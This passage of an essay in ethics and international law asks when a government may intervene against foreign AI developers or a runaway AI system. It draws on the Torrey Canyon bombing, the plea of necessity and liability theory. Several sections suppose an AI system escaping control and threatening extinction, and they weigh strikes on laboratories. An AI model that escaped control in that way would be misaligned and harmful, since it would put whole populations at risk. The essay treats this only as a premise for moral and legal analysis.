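Ministers gave conflicting accounts of whether they had needed anyone's permission. Two days after the wreck, the Defense Secretary told Parliament that the government couldn't set fire to the ship until its owners agreed. Wilson said afterwards that the law had never held the government back. In a later debate recorded in Hansard, the Labour MP Elystan Morgan said that bombing a ship was "totally different" from bombing a wreck. His distinction matters morally as well as legally. By March 28 nobody was on board and the owners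 had given up, so the bombs destroyed almost nothing that anyone still wanted.

A Liberian inquiry found the captain at fault for the wreck because of the route he chose. But Britain's reason for bombing the tanker didn't depend on his mistake, and would have been just as good if a freak wave had thrown the ship onto the reef.

No country protested. Two years later, governments agreed on a treaty about intervening at sea after oil accidents, and *International Maritime Conventions Volume III* begins the treaty's history with the *Torrey Canyon*. Under the treaty, a coastal state may act against a foreign ship on the high seas if an accident creates a grave and imminent danger of serious oil pollution. Except in extreme urgency, it must first consult the country whose flag the ship flies. It must also keep its measures proportionate and pay for any damage beyond what was reasonably necessary.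 It may not use the treaty against warships. A 1973 protocol added dangerous substances other than oil, but nothing comparable exists for AI accidents.

### Necessity in international law

In 1967 Britain offered no legal justification for the bombing. *State responsibility* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, used the bombing as an example of *necessity*. A state that pleads necessity admits that it acted against an international obligation, but argues that doing so was the only way to protect something essential. Unlike self-defense, necessity doesn't depend on what the other state has done, so it is the nearest thing in international law to a lesser-evil justification.

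The Commission set strict conditions:

- The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril". If there is another lawful way, including cooperation with other states, the plea fails even if that way is more expensive.
- The act must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state or of the international community.
- The state that pleads necessity must not have contributed substantially to the situation.

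Hungary failed to meet these conditions when it pleaded necessity before the International Court of Justice for abandoning a joint dam project on the Danube over environmental fears. In its 1997 judgment, the court accepted that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is already certain to happen. But it found that Hungary could have addressed its concerns in other ways and had helped to create the situation.

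A government that wanted to interfere with a foreign AI program would have similar trouble. The Commission allows for some scientific uncertainty, but the evidence reasonably available at the time must clearly establish the danger. A survey of worried researchers would probably not be enough. The United States and China would also have to explain why their own companies' race to build AI hadn't contributed to the danger.

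Even a government that met every condition for pleading necessity could not use the plea to justify a military attack on another country. The Commission leaves the use of force to other rules, mainly those of the UN Charter. It adds that necessity can never excuse breaking a *peremptory norm*, a rule from which no state may depart, such as the ban on aggression. The law was looser in the nineteenth century. In 1837 British forces entered the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a ship supplying rebels in Canada. The Commission thinks Britain was really pleading necessity, although people usually call the case self-defense. Germany's invasion of Belgium in 1914 is the Commission's example of how states can abuse the plea.

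The *Torrey Canyon* was a merchant ship on the high seas with no one aboard. A data center in Shanghai is on another state's territory and has people inside, so a government that bombed it would have to show that it was acting in self-defense or had the Security Council's approval. A plea of necessity might be more useful to the government if it only cut a runaway system's connection to the internet, assuming that this didn't count as force.

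### When the host state is unwilling or unable to act

Some governments claim a wider right to use force on foreign soil. Under the *unwilling or unable doctrine*, a state that has suffered an armed attack by a private group may strike the group in another country without that country's consent if the country won't or can't stop the group itself. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (2023), traces such arguments through Turkey's operations in northern Iraq in the 1990s and the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. The doctrine is controversial because the country whose territory is struck may not have attacked anyone.

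Terranova expects private groups to use AI as a weapon, and fears that the poorest countries will be the least able to stop them. Powerful states could then repeatedly violate these countries' territory, even though the countries had done nothing wrong. She would prefer to drop the word "unable" from the doctrine, so that a country would lose its protection only if it was unwilling to act. This would bring the doctrine closer to the idea of liability.

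The doctrine fits AI accidents badly. Developers who lose control of a system aren't attacking anybody, and lawyers would have to decide whether harm done by the system itself could count as an armed attack. The argument for applying the doctrine is weaker still if the accident hasn't happened yet.

Suppose, though, that a system escapes in a small country where nobody knows how to shut it down. Other countries should offer to help, and the government would probably accept, so they wouldn't need force. If the government had collapsed and there was nobody to ask, foreign engineers could surely enter the laboratory and cut the power, much as a neighbor may put out a fire in an empty house. But if they had to kill a guard who thought they were burglars, they would wrong him, because he would still have his rights even though his government's failure had left them without a milder option.

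### Tadros on duties to bear a cost

On this reasoning, the guard isn't liable because he isn't responsible for the danger. Tadros rejects that inference. In his example, you have a duty to sacrifice a finger to save a drowning child, although you didn't push the child into the pond. If you refuse, others may force you to do it without wronging you, because they make you give only what you already owed. Tadros concludes that McMahan's account is too restrictive. He adds in a note that once you have refused, others may perhaps do you more harm than the loss of a finger, because you could have avoided that harm by doing your duty.

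This explains why mild measures against blameless people often don't seem to wrong them. Once the officers had told Mallon about the typhoid, she had a duty to stop cooking, and they could enforce it. Likewise, if a developer who couldn't have known of the danger learns of it and refuses to stop her training run, a government could stop the run by force, and might not have to be quite as careful with the rest of her equipment.

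Tadros's view may leave people with too little protection, because a duty to rescue can fall on anyone. Suppose a hospital next to the laboratory owns the only computers that could stop an escaped system. The hospital would seem to be liable to lose them, just as the laboratory is liable to lose its own. Duties of rescue also seem to grow with the number of people in danger. If you must lose a finger to save one child, perhaps you must lose an arm to save a hundred and your life to save a million. If so, nobody would be immune once enough people were in danger, and a nurse would have no more protection than the engineer who built the system.

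Tadros can answer that there is a limit to what anyone must give up. He also thinks that using people is harder to justify than removing a threat they pose, and that McMahan needs this distinction too, to avoid making too many civilians liable in war. This distinction would protect the nurse from a government that wanted to use her. It is less clear how much it would protect her from a bomb aimed at the laboratory next door, which would kill her without using her. Tadros's view is therefore more convincing about computers and lost income than about lives. In a catastrophe, his view would need a firm limit on how much one person must sacrifice for many.

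### What a government owes people who are not liable

If a harm goes beyond what someone has a duty to bear, and they aren't liable to it in any other way, it can be justified only as the lesser evil, which is a much more demanding standard than liability. McMahan imagines a hiker on a narrow, wobbly bridge who will fall to her death if anyone runs across it. He thinks that one person fleeing a murderer may not run across to save himself, but he is willing to suppose that five people may. If the hiker were the murderer's accomplice, one fleeing person would probably be enough. Nobody knows exactly how many people must be in danger to justify killing an innocent hiker or harming an innocent engineer.

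People who benefit from a justified harm should pay for it. The International Law Commission leaves open when a state that pleads necessity must pay compensation, but it explains that without the possibility of compensation, a state could shift the burden of protecting itself onto an innocent country. Hungary accepted that it would have to compensate its partner even if its plea of necessity succeeded.

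Britain had spent about £2 million on the *Torrey Canyon* by early April 1967 and set out to recover it from the owners, since their ship had caused the damage. One AI accident could leave a company both owing money and owed it. A careful company might owe damages to the hospitals its system had harmed, while the government owed the company for the servers it had wiped, and the two sums would partly cancel out. A government that knows it will have to pay for false alarms also has a reason to check its evidence, though no payment can compensate an engineer it kills.

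It is harder to say whether the engineers may fight back. Bazargan's view that people may resist an attack justified as a lesser evil seems right about modest forms of resistance, such as hiding or moving to another building. It is less convincing when resistance would bring the danger back. A healthy carrier of a deadly disease may not infect a village to escape confinement. Similarly, an engineer would be sacrificing thousands of people to save herself if she shot down a bomber and left a runaway system able to kill them. Her permission to resist seems to weaken as the justification for the attack gets stronger.

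A person under attack has the best case for fighting back if the attack is a mistake. Engineers who have tested their system and found it safe will naturally think an attack on it is a mistake. A government should therefore expect honest people to resist even when it is right about the danger, and it should weigh the likely casualties before it attacks.

### Whether the risk of extinction makes liability irrelevant

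If an AI system is certain to kill everyone, there is a persuasive argument that saving eight billion people would justify killing a few engineers, whether or not they are liable. If the system were going to kill everyone tomorrow unless somebody bombed the building tonight, the engineers would lose only a day of life. McMahan forbids killing nonresponsible people to save one person, with a possible exception for those who would unavoidably die soon anyway. But if the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the engineers will probably live if left alone, and killing them takes decades of life from them.

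Liability can seem irrelevant when a strike would reduce the risk of human extinction, because even a small reduction saves many expected lives. Suppose that a strike will kill 1,000 people, and that a lesser-evil justification requires it to save 100 lives for each person it kills who isn't liable. If none of the victims is liable, the strike must save 100,000 expected lives. In a world of eight billion people, it would do so by lowering the chance of extinction by one in 80,000. If all the victims were liable and the strike had to save only one life for each of them, one in eight million would be enough. No forecaster can tell those two probabilities apart, and a strike that lowered the chance of extinction by even a tenth of a percentage point would easily meet both requirements.

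That calculation leaves out the danger of war. Suppose the strike also has a 1 percent chance of starting a war that would kill 100 million people, which adds a million expected deaths. Hardly any of those people would be liable to defensive harm. At 100 lives saved for each death, the strike would have to save another 100 million expected lives, so it would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1.25 percentage points. That is a thousand times more than before, and would be hard to achieve with an attack that might only delay the program.

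In this version, treating all 1,000 people in the building as liable would lower the required number of lives by only about 0.1 percent. Their liability hardly matters to the decision because the strike mainly endangers people outside the building. It matters much more for measures that mostly affect the developers, such as wiping their servers or arresting their directors. In those cases, liability affects how strong the evidence must be, who should bear the losses and whether the government must pay for them.

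Some philosophers think extinction would be far worse than eight billion deaths because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. If so, an even smaller probability would justify a strike. But this reasoning can justify almost anything. It could have supported bombing Los Alamos in 1945, if someone had believed there was a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

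Rival governments could also use the same argument against each other, as Ferzan warned about countries stockpiling weapons. McMahan points out that the Bush administration accused Iraq of having weapons of mass destruction, a recent history of aggressive war and a habit of making threats, and that all of this was also true of the United States. If the United States and China each attacked the other's laboratories to prevent a small chance of extinction, the attacks themselves might cause a catastrophe.

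The Commission's demand for clear evidence would block most such attacks. It would also forbid some that would have saved many lives, because a real danger may be hard to prove until it is too late to stop. A government with a serious but unproven fear can show the company its evidence and offer to pay it to wait, as New York could have paid Mallon to stop working as a cook.
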